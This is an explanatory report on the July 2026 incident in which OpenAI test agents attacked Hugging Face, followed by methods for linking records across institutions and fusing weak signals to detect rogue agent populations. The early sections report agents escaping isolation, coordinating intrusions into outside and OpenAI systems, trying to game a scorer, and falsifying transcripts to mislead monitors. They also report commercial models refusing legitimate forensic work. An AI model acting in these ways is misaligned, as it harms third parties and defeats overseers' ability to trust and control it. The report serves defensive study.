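A victim normally could not have seen even this much. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later forensic account, which covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters of related activity. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from the agents' logs, which its staff had retrieved from the outside sandbox while fighting the intrusion, and then matched them to its own platform's logs. Much of its evidence therefore came from a machine it did not own, and the hospital in the earlier example would have nothing comparable.

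Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the logs with commercial AI models, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The models unexpectedly refused much of the work because the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. For a short time, then, another AI lab was receiving part of the evidence, and its filters were treating it as misuse. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the openly published model that later completed Zhou and Freeman's replication tests, and ran it on its own hardware. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

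### What the agents' transcripts added

Far more was visible from inside OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at the company's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and did not pay them.

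OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found the message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. At the height of the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in.

Hugging Face had counted actions but had no way to count agents, and its forensic account of late July still uses the singular "the agent". It also could not see how the agents divided up the work. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent had issued about 10% of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work traceable to that agent. An investigator could not have recovered this chain of instructions from only the commands that reached Hugging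 Face's servers.

The two sides also reached different conclusions about the motive. Hugging Face concluded that the intruder wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI said much the same in its statement of 21 July. After reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues came to think that the main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to make the scorer pass them anyway. The motive affects what investigators should expect next. An intruder who wants the solutions has little reason to continue after finding them, but one studying the scorer may target anything connected with the test, including OpenAI's own systems.

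Even an owner's records should be read with care. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed ways to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the outside investigators were reading a different set of records. Their investigation also did not cover the warning signs in May or OpenAI's own response. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators report no important redactions apart from the ones they flag.

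### How the two companies made the link

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. By then each company held a large part of the evidence, but neither saw the connection, even though they were in touch.

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity around the package server. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. In this activity, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Some of them ran on a different internal model and reused material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI therefore discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack while investigating a second intrusion, and might have taken longer to discover it otherwise.

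On 20 July, responders searched files they had preserved from the account at Organization 1, found Hugging Face credentials, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and that its investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account.

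*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a simpler account, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August. In this account, OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked, learned that they already had been, and realised that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's report supports this outline, but says only that the two credentials made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident. The server name and the storage account then strengthened the case.

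That caution was reasonable, because Hugging Face was replacing many secrets as a precaution, and the agents had found some of their Hugging Face credentials on public pages, where other intruders could have found them too. The shared storage account was better evidence, though its login details had also leaked. The name of OpenAI's internal server was probably the strongest evidence of the three, because there are few innocent reasons for it to appear in traces of a break-in at another company.

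OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face's investigators first saw that name, or whether they recognised whose it was. If it was in the logs they had by 16 July, they could in principle have called OpenAI four days earlier. There was also some risk that OpenAI would confuse the attack with a separate incident. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that on 20 July OpenAI described how a pre-release model had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code host GitHub.

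Two companies made the link through direct contact. No CERT, ISAC or police force made it, although Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement by 16 July. The outside services were among the last to hear. On 28 July, a week after announcing its role, OpenAI was still finding accounts that its agents had used and notifying the services' owners.

Published accounts give different dates for several steps, mostly because they count different things.

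| Event | Dates given | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get out to the internet | 8 July (OpenAI); around 9 July (The Straits Times' sources) | Agents got out more than once, and OpenAI records another case on 9 July |
| The attack begins | 9 July (Forlini); 11 July (OpenAI, and a Hugging Face co-founder in The Straits Times) | The earlier date includes preparation on outside machines |
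| OpenAI first contacts Hugging Face | 16 July (Willison); 17 July (OpenAI); around 20 July (The Straits Times) | The first contact was a customer's enquiry, which some sources may not have counted |
| OpenAI sees signs that lead it to the attack | 18 to 19 July (Forlini, citing Reuters); 19 July (OpenAI) | The press account gives only a weekend |

Hugging Face's description fits the later starting date. A forum post by skybrian, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying the agent spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. That is about the time between the first leak of internal data on 11 July and the last recorded action on the afternoon of 13 July. It is less clear when the FBI became involved. Reuters' sources said someone had alerted the bureau before OpenAI noticed the attack, and the FBI declined to comment.

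The fusion delay was eleven days if we take the first fragment to be the earliest action in Hugging Face's reconstruction, on 9 July, or just over three weeks if we take it to be OpenAI's alert of 27 June. The joint assessment came a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, but it was still useful because OpenAI had other agents to stop and credentials to cancel.

Schneier thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Between 16 and 20 July, nothing Hugging Face had published ruled out that origin.

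### A wiki, a health portal and three breached organisations

The evidence was split differently in other incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents also used a German-language wiki as a message board. The board on the package server was visible only inside OpenAI, but anybody who opened the right page of the wiki could have read the notes there. They were hard to recognise as messages between agents. A wiki's operator can see the text of an edit and an account name or internet address, and strange notes from an unknown visitor look like spam or vandalism. Only a lab that searched its transcripts for the wiki's address could be sure which test had produced the notes. The operators of the other websites in Nolan's September report may have held similar partial evidence.

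The second case involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents accessed a Medicare portal in June. OpenAI had the relevant transcripts but did not find the access in them until August, and it told the Australian government in September. Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay but would not have shortened the second, because by August OpenAI knew what had happened and only had to decide whom to tell and then tell them.

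The portal's operator may have had records of the June visits all along. Unless its staff had already found something suspicious, they would have had no reason to check those records before OpenAI's report arrived. Some of the records could have been deleted by then, since many organisations keep detailed access logs for only a limited time.

Anthropic also discovered its models' intrusions itself, when a review of past test runs showed that they had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Those organisations had the evidence of intrusion, Anthropic had the transcripts, and a testing partner knew how it had set up the test environment. Because of their misunderstanding about internet access, neither the partner nor Anthropic had reason to suspect that the targets were real.

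News of another company's incident had prompted that search, which is a modest argument for publishing early, incomplete accounts, as Hugging Face did on 16 July. Readers at another lab can check whether the same thing has happened there without knowing who was responsible. Such checks are still slow when they depend on publicity, and the reporting schemes launched since then are partly meant to replace publicity with something more regular.

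### The advantage of having an owner

All these agents ran on computers that their developers controlled or had arranged to use for tests. OpenAI could search the transcripts, compare the credentials its agents had collected with those Hugging Face had lost, and switch off the evaluation. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created. By 25 July, the company had stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack.

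The attack had also begun to fade before anybody at OpenAI intervened. Wijk and colleagues found that by the morning of 12 July many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator they identified. This and a lack of useful results helped reduce the activity against Hugging Face. Hugging Face's defenders deserve credit for removing the intruders from its systems, but OpenAI had limited the agents' working time in advance, and a population that paid for its own computing would not have that limit.

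A self-funded population might have no owner. In that case, Hugging Face could still have reported that autonomous agents had attacked it, and it might still have recovered logs from the sandbox, but no developer would have called on 20 July with a matching list of credentials. Investigators would have had to piece the group together from hosting records, storage accounts and any payments the agents had made. OpenAI's report describes no payments in the July attack, so the case doesn't show whether a bank or card company would have noticed anything.

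The attack would also have been harder to trace through the outside services. The application on Modal belonged to a customer who had left it exposed, and the storage account belonged to somebody whose login details had leaked. An investigator who asked either service for the customer's name would have found someone who had no part in the attack.

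## Linking records held by different institutions

OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their files by exact match, which is the simplest and usually the strongest way to show that records held by different institutions concern the same actor. If a cloud company, a payment firm and a forum owner with a complaint all hold the same email address, anyone who can see all three files can connect them in minutes. When the files share nothing that distinctive, investigators have to combine weaker similarities.

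### Exact matches on shared identifiers

Before comparing two institutions' records, analysts put them into the same format. They convert email addresses to lower case, give phone numbers a country code and convert every timestamp to one time zone. Then they look for values that occur in both sets of records.

The value of a match depends on how many other people could have the same identifier. A card number or crypto wallet normally has one holder. An internet address may serve thousands of a mobile operator's customers at once, or pass from one cloud customer to the next within hours, so it means little without the time it was used. Chan and colleagues point out that the login tokens online services issue to agents identify an agent only within one service. They cannot connect the agent's activity there with its activity elsewhere, or connect a sub-agent with the agent that created it.

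The best link between a cloud account and a payment account is the payment itself. When a customer pays a cloud bill by card, both firms record the amount, the time and a reference number. That link disappears if the money goes through a reseller, a gift card or a cryptocurrency transfer. An abuse report usually contains only a username, some text, an IP address and a time. The cloud company that owned the address at that time can work out which customer was using it.

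Some links can be found without private records. Bollinger and colleagues propose using passive DNS (archives of which domain names pointed to which addresses) and certificate transparency logs (public registers of the certificates websites use to prove their identity). Two websites that have used the same server or certificate may have the same operator, though cheap web hosts put many unrelated customers on one server.

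### Adding up partial agreement

*A Theory for Record Linkage*, published by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter in 1969, gives a general method for linking records when no single field is enough to establish a match. For each field, the analyst estimates the probability *m* that two records agree if they belong to the same actor, and the probability *u* that they agree if they don't. Agreement on a field multiplies the odds of a true match by the likelihood ratio m/u. Analysts often use log2(m/u) so that they can add the values for each field instead of multiplying them.

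Suppose a payment firm suspects one of its accounts, and the same actor also holds one of the million accounts at a cloud company. The odds that any given cloud account is the right one start at about 1 to 1,000,000. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The firms compare three fields: a device fingerprint (a summary of the hardware and browser settings that a website can read), the cloud region the customer logs in from, and the domain of the recovery email address.

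| Field that agrees | m | u | m/u | log2(m/u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device fingerprint | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 6,000 | 12.6 |
| Cloud region | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Recovery-email domain | 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 | 9.0 |

If the fields are independent, their ratios multiply to 13.5 million, which turns the starting odds into about 13.5 to 1, or a probability of 93%. In base-2 logarithms, the three fields add 23.7 and the starting odds subtract 19.9, leaving about 3.8. Without the recovery-email domain, the odds are 0.027 to 1, a probability of less than 3%.

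Among a million unrelated accounts, about 20 would match on both device fingerprint and region by chance, so the right account, if it also matched on both, would be one of about 21 candidates. Requiring the email domain to match as well cuts the expected number of chance matches to 0.02. But the right account matches on all three fields only 27% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5), so a rule that required all three to match would miss almost three-quarters of true links.

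For that reason the method also counts disagreement, which multiplies the odds by (1 − m)/(1 − u). If the fingerprint and the email domain agree but the region differs, the odds drop to 0.375 to 1. A matching region adds little, because a fifth of all customers share it, but a different region counts heavily against a match.

Independence is the weakest assumption in the example. A company that gives its staff identical laptops also gives them email addresses at one domain, so strangers who share a fingerprint are unusually likely to share a domain. If one in ten of them shares a domain, the third ratio falls from 500 to 5 and the final odds fall to 0.135 to 1. The starting odds are also generous, because they assume that the actor has an account at this particular cloud company. If the chance of that is only one in ten, the final odds are about 1.35 to 1, even with the third ratio at 500.

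Fellegi and Sunter set two cut-offs. Pairs above the higher one count as links, pairs below the lower one are rejected, and a person examines those in between. At odds of 13.5 to 1 that a link is correct, about one link in fifteen would be wrong. That is accurate enough to open a file, but a firm that closed accounts on this basis would regularly close the wrong ones.

Analysts can estimate *u* easily, because almost any two records picked at random belong to different people. Estimating *m* normally requires a set of known matches, and none exists for a rogue population. Analysts would have to borrow figures from ordinary fraud, which may be badly wrong for agents.

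### From linked pairs to groups

A population would have many accounts, so analysts build a graph in which each record is a point and each link is a line. The simplest way to find groups is to treat all records connected directly or through other records as one cluster. If a cloud account shares a device with a payment account, and the payment account shares a wallet with a lab account, all three belong to one cluster, even though the cloud and lab accounts have no direct link.

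The same property makes the method fragile, because a single false link can merge two unrelated groups. Suppose there are two groups of 50 accounts, such as a set of agents and the customers of a small web agency, which gives 2,500 possible pairs between them. If each pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false link, there is about a 92% chance that at least one will occur and merge the groups into a cluster of 100.

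Shared services and stolen accounts cause many such errors. A single exit address on a privacy network may link thousands of strangers. After the July attack, a crude clustering program would have grouped the agents with the owner of the storage account they had broken into, along with that owner's devices and payment cards.

Analysts can ignore identifiers that too many records share, require two independent links before they join groups, or use algorithms that find dense clusters and remove the few links between them. They should also keep the evidence for each link so that they can undo a merge later. Stricter linking rules would split agents whose accounts are connected by only one link into dozens of small clusters, and investigators would underestimate the size of the population. Even a correctly drawn cluster may not be rogue, so investigators have to establish that separately.

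### New identities and familiar behaviour

Agents can open accounts faster than people can, and they need not reuse old ones. Suppose they create a new virtual machine and a new mailbox for every account, so that *m* falls to 0.01 for both the device fingerprint and the email domain. If all three fields agreed, the odds would be only 0.0045 to 1, and only about one true pair in 11,000 would agree on all three.

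Accounts opened under fresh identities may still be linked in other ways. Somebody has to fund them, and the money may come from a common source. Copies that share files need somewhere to keep them, which is how the storage account became evidence in July. An investigator facing well-prepared agents would therefore do better to look for common funding and places where copies share files than for matching account details.

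Behaviour is another possible link. Investigators sometimes connect anonymous accounts through writing style, because people write differently. Copies of a language model also have a recognisable style, but they share it with everyone else who uses that model. Suppose accounts in the same population match on style 90% of the time, and one customer in twenty lawfully runs the same model with the same tools. An account in the population is then 18 times as likely to match as a lawful customer's account, but among a million lawful accounts, 50,000 would also match. Bollinger and colleagues' idea of looking for habits in how agents set up servers has the same limitation if the habits come from the model.

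Behaviour that comes from the agents' instructions or history is more distinctive. Two accounts that send a lab the same long, unusual instructions probably have a common origin, unless someone has published the instructions as a template. A private project name or a mistake copied between configuration files could be equally strong evidence. Differences in style can also mislead, because one population that uses several models might look like several populations.

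### Comparing lists without exchanging them

These comparisons require someone to see both sets of records, but firms are reluctant to hand over their customer lists. They might try exchanging hashes instead, which are fixed-length codes that a standard formula produces from each entry. Hashes give little protection when there are few enough possible entries to try them all. There are about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so a computer can hash every one and match the results against the hashes a firm has shared.

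*Private set intersection* is a family of techniques that let two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. One well-known version works like this for a cloud company and a payment firm:

1. The firms agree on a format for email addresses, on a public rule that turns each address into a number, and on a very large prime number.
2. Each firm picks a secret number and tells nobody.
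3. The cloud company raises each of its numbers to the power of its secret, divides by the prime, keeps only the remainders and sends them to the payment firm.
4. The payment firm does the same to those remainders with its own secret and returns them in the same order. It also sends its own list, which it has treated with its secret and shuffled.
5. The cloud company applies its secret to the payment firm's list. Both lists have now been through both secrets.
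6. The cloud company looks for results that occur in both lists. Because the order of the two secrets makes no difference, an address that both firms hold produces the same result in each.

For example, suppose an address is converted to the number 4, the prime is 23, and the secrets are 3 for the cloud company and 5 for the payment firm. The cloud company raises 4 to the power of 3 to get 64, then divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, 18. The payment firm raises 18 to the power of 5 and gets a remainder of 3. Starting from its own copy of the address, the payment firm raises 4 to the power of 5 and gets a remainder of 12. The cloud company raises 12 to the power of 3 and also gets a remainder of 3. If the prime is hundreds of digits long, neither firm can feasibly work out the other's secret or recover the addresses that do not match.

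Each firm still learns roughly how long the other's list is, and the cloud company learns which of its customers are on the payment firm's list. If that is a list of suspects, the cloud company also learns that those customers are under suspicion. A dishonest firm can add guessed addresses to its list to find out whether the other firm holds them, and repeated runs show when an entry appears or disappears. The firms can limit some of these leaks, for example by capping the number of queries or by shuffling the returned list so that it reveals only the number of matches.

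The technique also finds only exact matches. It would connect two accounts that share a recovery address but miss agents that use a new address for each account. After a match, somebody still has to open the underlying records and needs legal permission to share them.

### Aurora and Hertha

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, has run two experiments on what connected data adds to the search for illicit payment networks. *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses, who banked with 29 institutions in six countries. The simulation included laundering schemes that moved money through layers of accounts or split it into sums below reporting thresholds. The project then compared what detection methods could find using data from one institution, one country or all six countries.

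When each institution worked alone, simple rules of the kind that banks commonly use found at most 25% of the launderers. Machine-learning models found more than twice as many from the same isolated data. A graph neural network, which learns from the connections between accounts as well as the accounts themselves, found about 80% with the cross-border data.

The team then added privacy protections. It had hoped to use homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, for everything, but the encrypted transactions were too large to process even with 70 gigabytes of memory. Instead, it encrypted only the identifying details and added random noise to the payment data. With these protections, analysis of a central cross-border pool found about 75% of the launderers and produced 80% fewer false alarms than isolated rules. BIS reports a threefold improvement in detection, but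 much of that came from replacing rules with machine learning. Pooling the data had a smaller effect, raising the share of launderers found from somewhat over 50% to about 75%.

In another arrangement, called *federated learning*, the institutions kept their transaction records to themselves and shared only what their models had learned. This found slightly under 70% of the launderers, close to the result for the central pool, but it often missed the connections between them. That is a serious shortcoming for detecting a rogue population, because several firms might each close a few suspicious accounts without anyone realising that the accounts belonged to one group.

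BIS ran the second experiment, *Project Hertha*, with the Bank of England. It also used synthetic data, but the data were closer to real banking. The team trained AI models on anonymised bank records and used them to simulate a year of British retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts, eight banks and 308 million transactions. It added 2,000 laundering schemes based on published reports and expert advice. About 1% of the accounts were illicit. Every method had to flag the same share of accounts, so none could score better by raising more alarms.

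The banks, which know their customers well but see only their own part of the network, found 44% of the illicit accounts. The operator of the payment system, which sees all the transfers but little about the customers, found 39%. When the banks added the operator's risk scores to their own models, they found 49%. For types of scheme left out of the training data, the share rose from 33% to 41%. These gains are much smaller than Aurora's headline figure, partly because the banks in Hertha already used good models.

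Hertha also tested anomaly detection, which used no labelled examples of crime. It found 6% of the illicit accounts, compared with 39% for models trained on past cases, and more than nine in ten of its alerts were false. Models trained on known schemes found 31% of the illicit accounts in unfamiliar schemes, so training on ordinary fraud might help somewhat with rogue populations. This evidence is limited, however, because the same team designed both sets of schemes.

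Both experiments also started with most of the linkage already done. Each payment record includes a sender and a recipient, so the simulated accounts were already connected. The data was also in a standard format and, in Aurora's case, had no missing fields. The models had to recognise a suspicious network, but not work out that a card, a server and a lab account belonged together. The results are therefore more informative about what analysts could do with a linked graph than about how to build one. In July 2025, the BIS web page for *Project Aurora* described trials with real-world data as the aim of a second phase.

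### Sharing hashes and signals in practice

Technology companies already run two schemes for sharing indicators of serious abuse. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, maintains a database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. A member that finds such material adds its hash, and other members can check their own services for the same item and decide for themselves whether to remove it. Many of the hashes are *perceptual hashes*, which change only slightly when somebody crops or compresses a picture, so near-copies still match.

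GIFCT's database matches copies of the same content but does not identify who posted them. The equivalent for AI agents would be hashes of their scripts, tools or model files. An unusual script found on two hacked machines would be good evidence of a common source. But agents can rewrite a script in seconds, and changing a single character completely changes an ordinary file hash. The hash of an openly published model would be stable but nearly useless, because every lawful user has the same file.

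Lantern, a programme against child sexual exploitation that the industry group Tech Coalition launched in 2023, comes closer to linking actors because its members can share account details as well as hashes, web addresses and keywords. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, it had 31 member companies at the end of 2025, three of them financial institutions. A member uploads a signal tagged with the type of abuse, and the others look for it on their own services. Lantern does not automate any enforcement, and members must find a violation of their own rules before they act.

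One Lantern case involved both technology and payment firms. Meta was investigating people who seemed to be producing and selling abuse material, and it shared signals about them through the programme. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used those signals to find a network of 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases. The Tech Coalition says it would otherwise have been difficult to recognise what the payments were for. Microsoft found related Xbox accounts. In a separate case, the games company Roblox used signals from Meta to find more accounts belonging to a user it had already banned, so account details can sometimes expose people who return under new names.

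Such links depend on account information, which made up only 6,941, or 0.7%, of the 983,602 signals members uploaded in 2025. Most of the rest were web addresses and hashes. The Tech Coalition wants members to send several details about each offender, which would raise the chance that at least one matches. It also wants them to send signals sooner, because old ones often point to accounts that companies have already dealt with. Both changes would matter even more for agents that replace their accounts every few days. At the end of 2025, only five members had connected their systems directly to the platform that hosts Lantern, and 22 used it manually.

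Lantern members reported action against 31,504 accounts in 2025, down from 102,082 in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, although more companies took an active part. Reporting is voluntary and companies keep changing how they count, so the fall doesn't show that Lantern became less effective. The totals also don't show how many matches were wrong. BSR, a consultancy that assessed the programme's effect on human rights, warned that signals lose their context as they pass between companies, and that a mistake can shut somebody out of several services at once. A lawful software firm falsely linked to rogue AI agents could lose its servers, model access and bank account in the same week.

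### Identifiers for agents

Linkage would be much easier if agents carried identifiers. Chan and colleagues propose an *agent ID*, a unique identifier for each running instance of an agent, protected by cryptography so that it is hard to forge. It could include other details, such as who has certified the agent and for what. The agent would present the same ID to a cloud company, a shop and a forum. A sub-agent's ID could refer back to the agent that created it, which would let investigators trace pieces of a harmful task to their source.

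Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name of the user behind each ID and release it when there is good reason, much as internet providers identify a customer in a criminal investigation. Matching records on the exact ID would replace most of the guesswork about devices and email domains, at least for agents whose operators comply.

A rogue agent could operate without an ID or use a stolen one, and a stolen ID would link the records to the wrong agent and perhaps to an innocent user. Chan and colleagues add that IDs are useful only if many services recognise them, and that a service used by both agents and ordinary programs would find it hard to require them, because ordinary programs have none. They suggest separate channels for agents, with faster access as an incentive, but an agent that can use a website as a person does could ignore those channels.

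A missing ID could become a signal if nearly all lawful agents carried IDs. Suppose rogue agents never carry them. If 95% of lawful agents do, a rogue agent is 20 times as likely as a lawful one to lack an ID. If only 20% do, the ratio is 1.25, and a missing ID is almost no evidence. Both ratios apply only when a service already knows that the traffic comes from an agent. A cloud company might look more closely at a customer because of a missing ID, but it could not use the missing ID to link that customer to anyone else, because agents without IDs have no identifier to match.

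## Weighing weak signals together, and the false alarms that result

When analysts have linked several institutions' records into one group of accounts, they still don't know whether the group is a rogue population or an ordinary customer with unusual habits. The invented case from the start is an example, if we assume that the rented GPU server, the prepaid card, the complaint about the lab's model and the failed logins at the hospital are correctly linked.

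### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds calculation for matching accounts was an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × the likelihood ratio of each signal

As in record linkage, multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent, both among rogue groups and among innocent ones. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

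Suppose one account group in a million is a rogue population, so the starting odds are about 1 to 1,000,000. If each of the four signals has a likelihood ratio of 10, together they multiply the odds by 10,000, which gives 0.01 to 1, a probability of about 1%. If each ratio is 30, they multiply the odds by 810,000, which gives 0.81 to 1, or about 45%.

Counting groups gives the same answer. Suppose one group in a million is rogue, and each of the four signals appears in 60% of rogue groups and 2% of innocent ones, a ratio of 30. The rogue group has a 13% chance of showing all four signals, and on average 0.16 innocent groups will show all four by chance. A group with all four is therefore almost as likely to be rogue as innocent, but analysts who insist on all four would miss 87% of rogue groups.

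| Signals required | Rogue groups found | Innocent groups flagged, per million |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 97% | 77,600 |
| At least 2 | 82% | 2,340 |
| At least 3 | 48% | 32 |
| All 4 | 13% | 0.16 |

Requiring three signals may be the best trade-off because a small team could check the 32 flagged groups by hand, although it still misses about half of the rogue populations. Each missing signal multiplies the odds that a group is rogue by about 0.41, so a group that shows three signals but not the fourth has only a 1.1% probability of being rogue.

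### Circular reporting

Now suppose the lab never received a complaint from the forum. It flagged the account because the cloud company had warned it about the customer, and it passed the warning on as its own. The analysts count four signals but have only three, because once the cloud company had sent its warning, the lab would have reported the account whether or not the customer was rogue. Three ratios of 30 multiply the odds by 27,000, and the probability falls from 45% to about 2.6%.

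In circular reporting, every report in the file may be accurate and the analysts' arithmetic may be correct, but they have multiplied by 30 one time too many because they counted the same observation more than once. To catch the error, they need to know who made the observation behind each report, when, and from which record. An alert labelled only "suspicious customer" doesn't include this information.

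Signals can also overlap without anybody copying anyone. A start-up that runs agents all day will use GPUs heavily and send a lot of traffic to a lab. If 20% rather than 2% of the innocent groups that show the first signal also show the second, the second signal's ratio falls from 30 to 3. With the other three ratios still at 30, the probability is 7.5%.

The same problem arises in disease monitoring. Lake, Colón-González and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service*, trained several programs to sort alarms from England's health records. The simplest, naive Bayes, multiplies probabilities as if every feature of an alarm were independent, and the researchers warn that it may count some evidence twice. It still did better than the programs that allowed for overlaps, picking out 51.5% of the alarms that experts had judged to need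 an alert. A program can rank alarms usefully even if its probabilities are too high, but telling whether a group is 45% or 3% likely to be rogue requires accurate probabilities.

Having several programs vote on the same data doesn't fix this, because voting adds no new observations. *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance* reports that such methods were generally slightly slower than the individual detection algorithms, but performed about as well as the fastest one when the comparison accounted for accuracy.

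### What each institution sends to the center

So far, the analysts have had all four signals. In practice, each institution would first decide what to send. Engineers study this problem as *decentralised detection*, in which separate sensors observe something and send short messages to a "fusion center". This is whatever combines the messages, usually a computer, and not one of the American government offices of that name.

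Suppose each institution follows the sensible rule of reporting only signals with a ratio above 100, to avoid bothering others with weak evidence. The center then receives none of the four signals of 30 in the example, even though together they would give a probability of 45%. But it does receive any lone signal with a ratio of 101, which gives a probability of only about one in 10,000.

The institutions could send their raw data instead. The center could work out the ratios itself, notice when two reports came from one observation, and reanalyze the data when a new kind of signal turned up. This is the most informative option but also the most expensive, because the center would have to store and protect the records of millions of innocent customers. Most firms would also refuse to hand them over.

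Each institution could send less data by sharing only a score, its own estimate of the likelihood ratio, which takes a few bytes per group. In theory little is lost, because the center needs only the ratios to apply Bayes' rule. *The Value of Feedback in Decentralized Detection* (2011) notes that even an institution limited to a few possible messages loses nothing by choosing among them based on the ratio alone. Each message would then stand for a range of ratios, and these ranges have to be fairly narrow. If the center learned only that each ratio lay between 10 and 100, the full evidence could support any probability from 1% to 99%.

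Scores have two practical drawbacks. Institutions must calculate them in comparable ways, or one firm's 30 will be another's 5. Scores also hide overlaps in the evidence, so each would need a short note of the observation behind it.

Yes/no alerts are the easiest to send and to explain to a customer's lawyer, but they discard the strength of the evidence, so the results depend heavily on where each institution sets its threshold. *Decentralized Multihypothesis Sequential Detection* (2010) treats finding good rules for turning observations into such messages as a main challenge of the field. If the four institutions lowered their thresholds to catch signals of 30, they would send about 80,000 alerts for every million groups. A computer could easily search these for groups with three or four alerts, but a team reading them one by one would be overwhelmed. Low thresholds therefore make sense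 only if a machine combines the alerts before people see them.

### Adding up evidence over time

Evidence about a group also arrives day by day. *Sequential detection* is the branch of statistics that deals with deciding, after each new observation, whether to raise an alarm or keep watching. Its best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page proposed in 1954. It keeps a running score:

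today's score = yesterday's score + log2(today's likelihood ratio), or zero if the result is negative

The method raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold. Resetting the score to zero prevents months of quiet behaviour from hiding a later change.

Suppose a signal appears on 60% of days if a group is rogue and on 20% of days if it is innocent. A day with the signal has a ratio of 3 and adds 1.6 to the score, while a day without it has a ratio of 0.5 and subtracts 1. A rogue group's score rises by about 0.55 a day on average, so it reaches a threshold of 10 in about 18 days. An innocent group's score usually stays near zero, and a false alarm takes at least 1,024 days (2 to the power of 10) on average. A million innocent groups could therefore cause nearly 1,000 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to 20 cuts false alarms to about one a day at most, but detection then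 takes about 36 days.

Every method of this kind trades speed against false alarms. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts that Page measured speed by the average time to detect a real change, and false alarms by the average time until one occurs. The mathematician Gary Lorden later showed that CUSUM gives the shortest worst-case delay in the limit where false alarms become very rare, according to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012). Analysts therefore can't expect a better formula to remove the delay, and would need better or more frequent signals. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives an example in which one approach needs 60 samples to detect a change, which takes two months if the samples are daily but one second if there are 60 a second. Institutions might similarly detect changes sooner by exchanging scores hourly instead of weekly.

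But they would gain less than the formula suggests. A customer who runs GPUs all night on Monday will probably do the same on Tuesday, whether it is a start-up or a rogue population. The second night adds little evidence, and a program that counts it as new evidence will raise too many alarms. This is similar to circular reporting, except that the repetition comes from the customer's habits.

CUSUM also partly solves the problem of missing reports. A payment firm that sees one independent signal with a ratio of 3 each week would never report any of them under a sending threshold of 100, but after five weeks their combined ratio is 243. For this reason, *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (2015) recommends applying the threshold to the accumulated score rather than to each new observation.

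The center can raise an alarm when the largest score it receives passes a threshold, or when the sum of the scores does. *Data-Efficient Quickest Outlying Sequence Detection in Sensor Networks* (2014) proposes an algorithm for each. In the main example, each of the four signals of 30 is worth 4.9 on the same logarithmic scale, so the largest score is only 4.9 but the sum is 19.6. The sum is therefore better for detecting a population that is faintly visible in four places, provided the institutions send scores as low as 4.9.

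### Ten thousand alerts and many chance patterns

An automated check with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alerts when very few of the accounts it screens are rogue. Suppose institutions run a check on 10 million accounts, and it wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent ones. It will produce about 10,000 false alerts. If there is one rogue population with ten accounts, and the check catches all ten, about one alert in a thousand is real. Reviewing the alerts at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or more than 300 working days for one person. An analyst who has closed 900 of them as harmless may review the next one less carefully.

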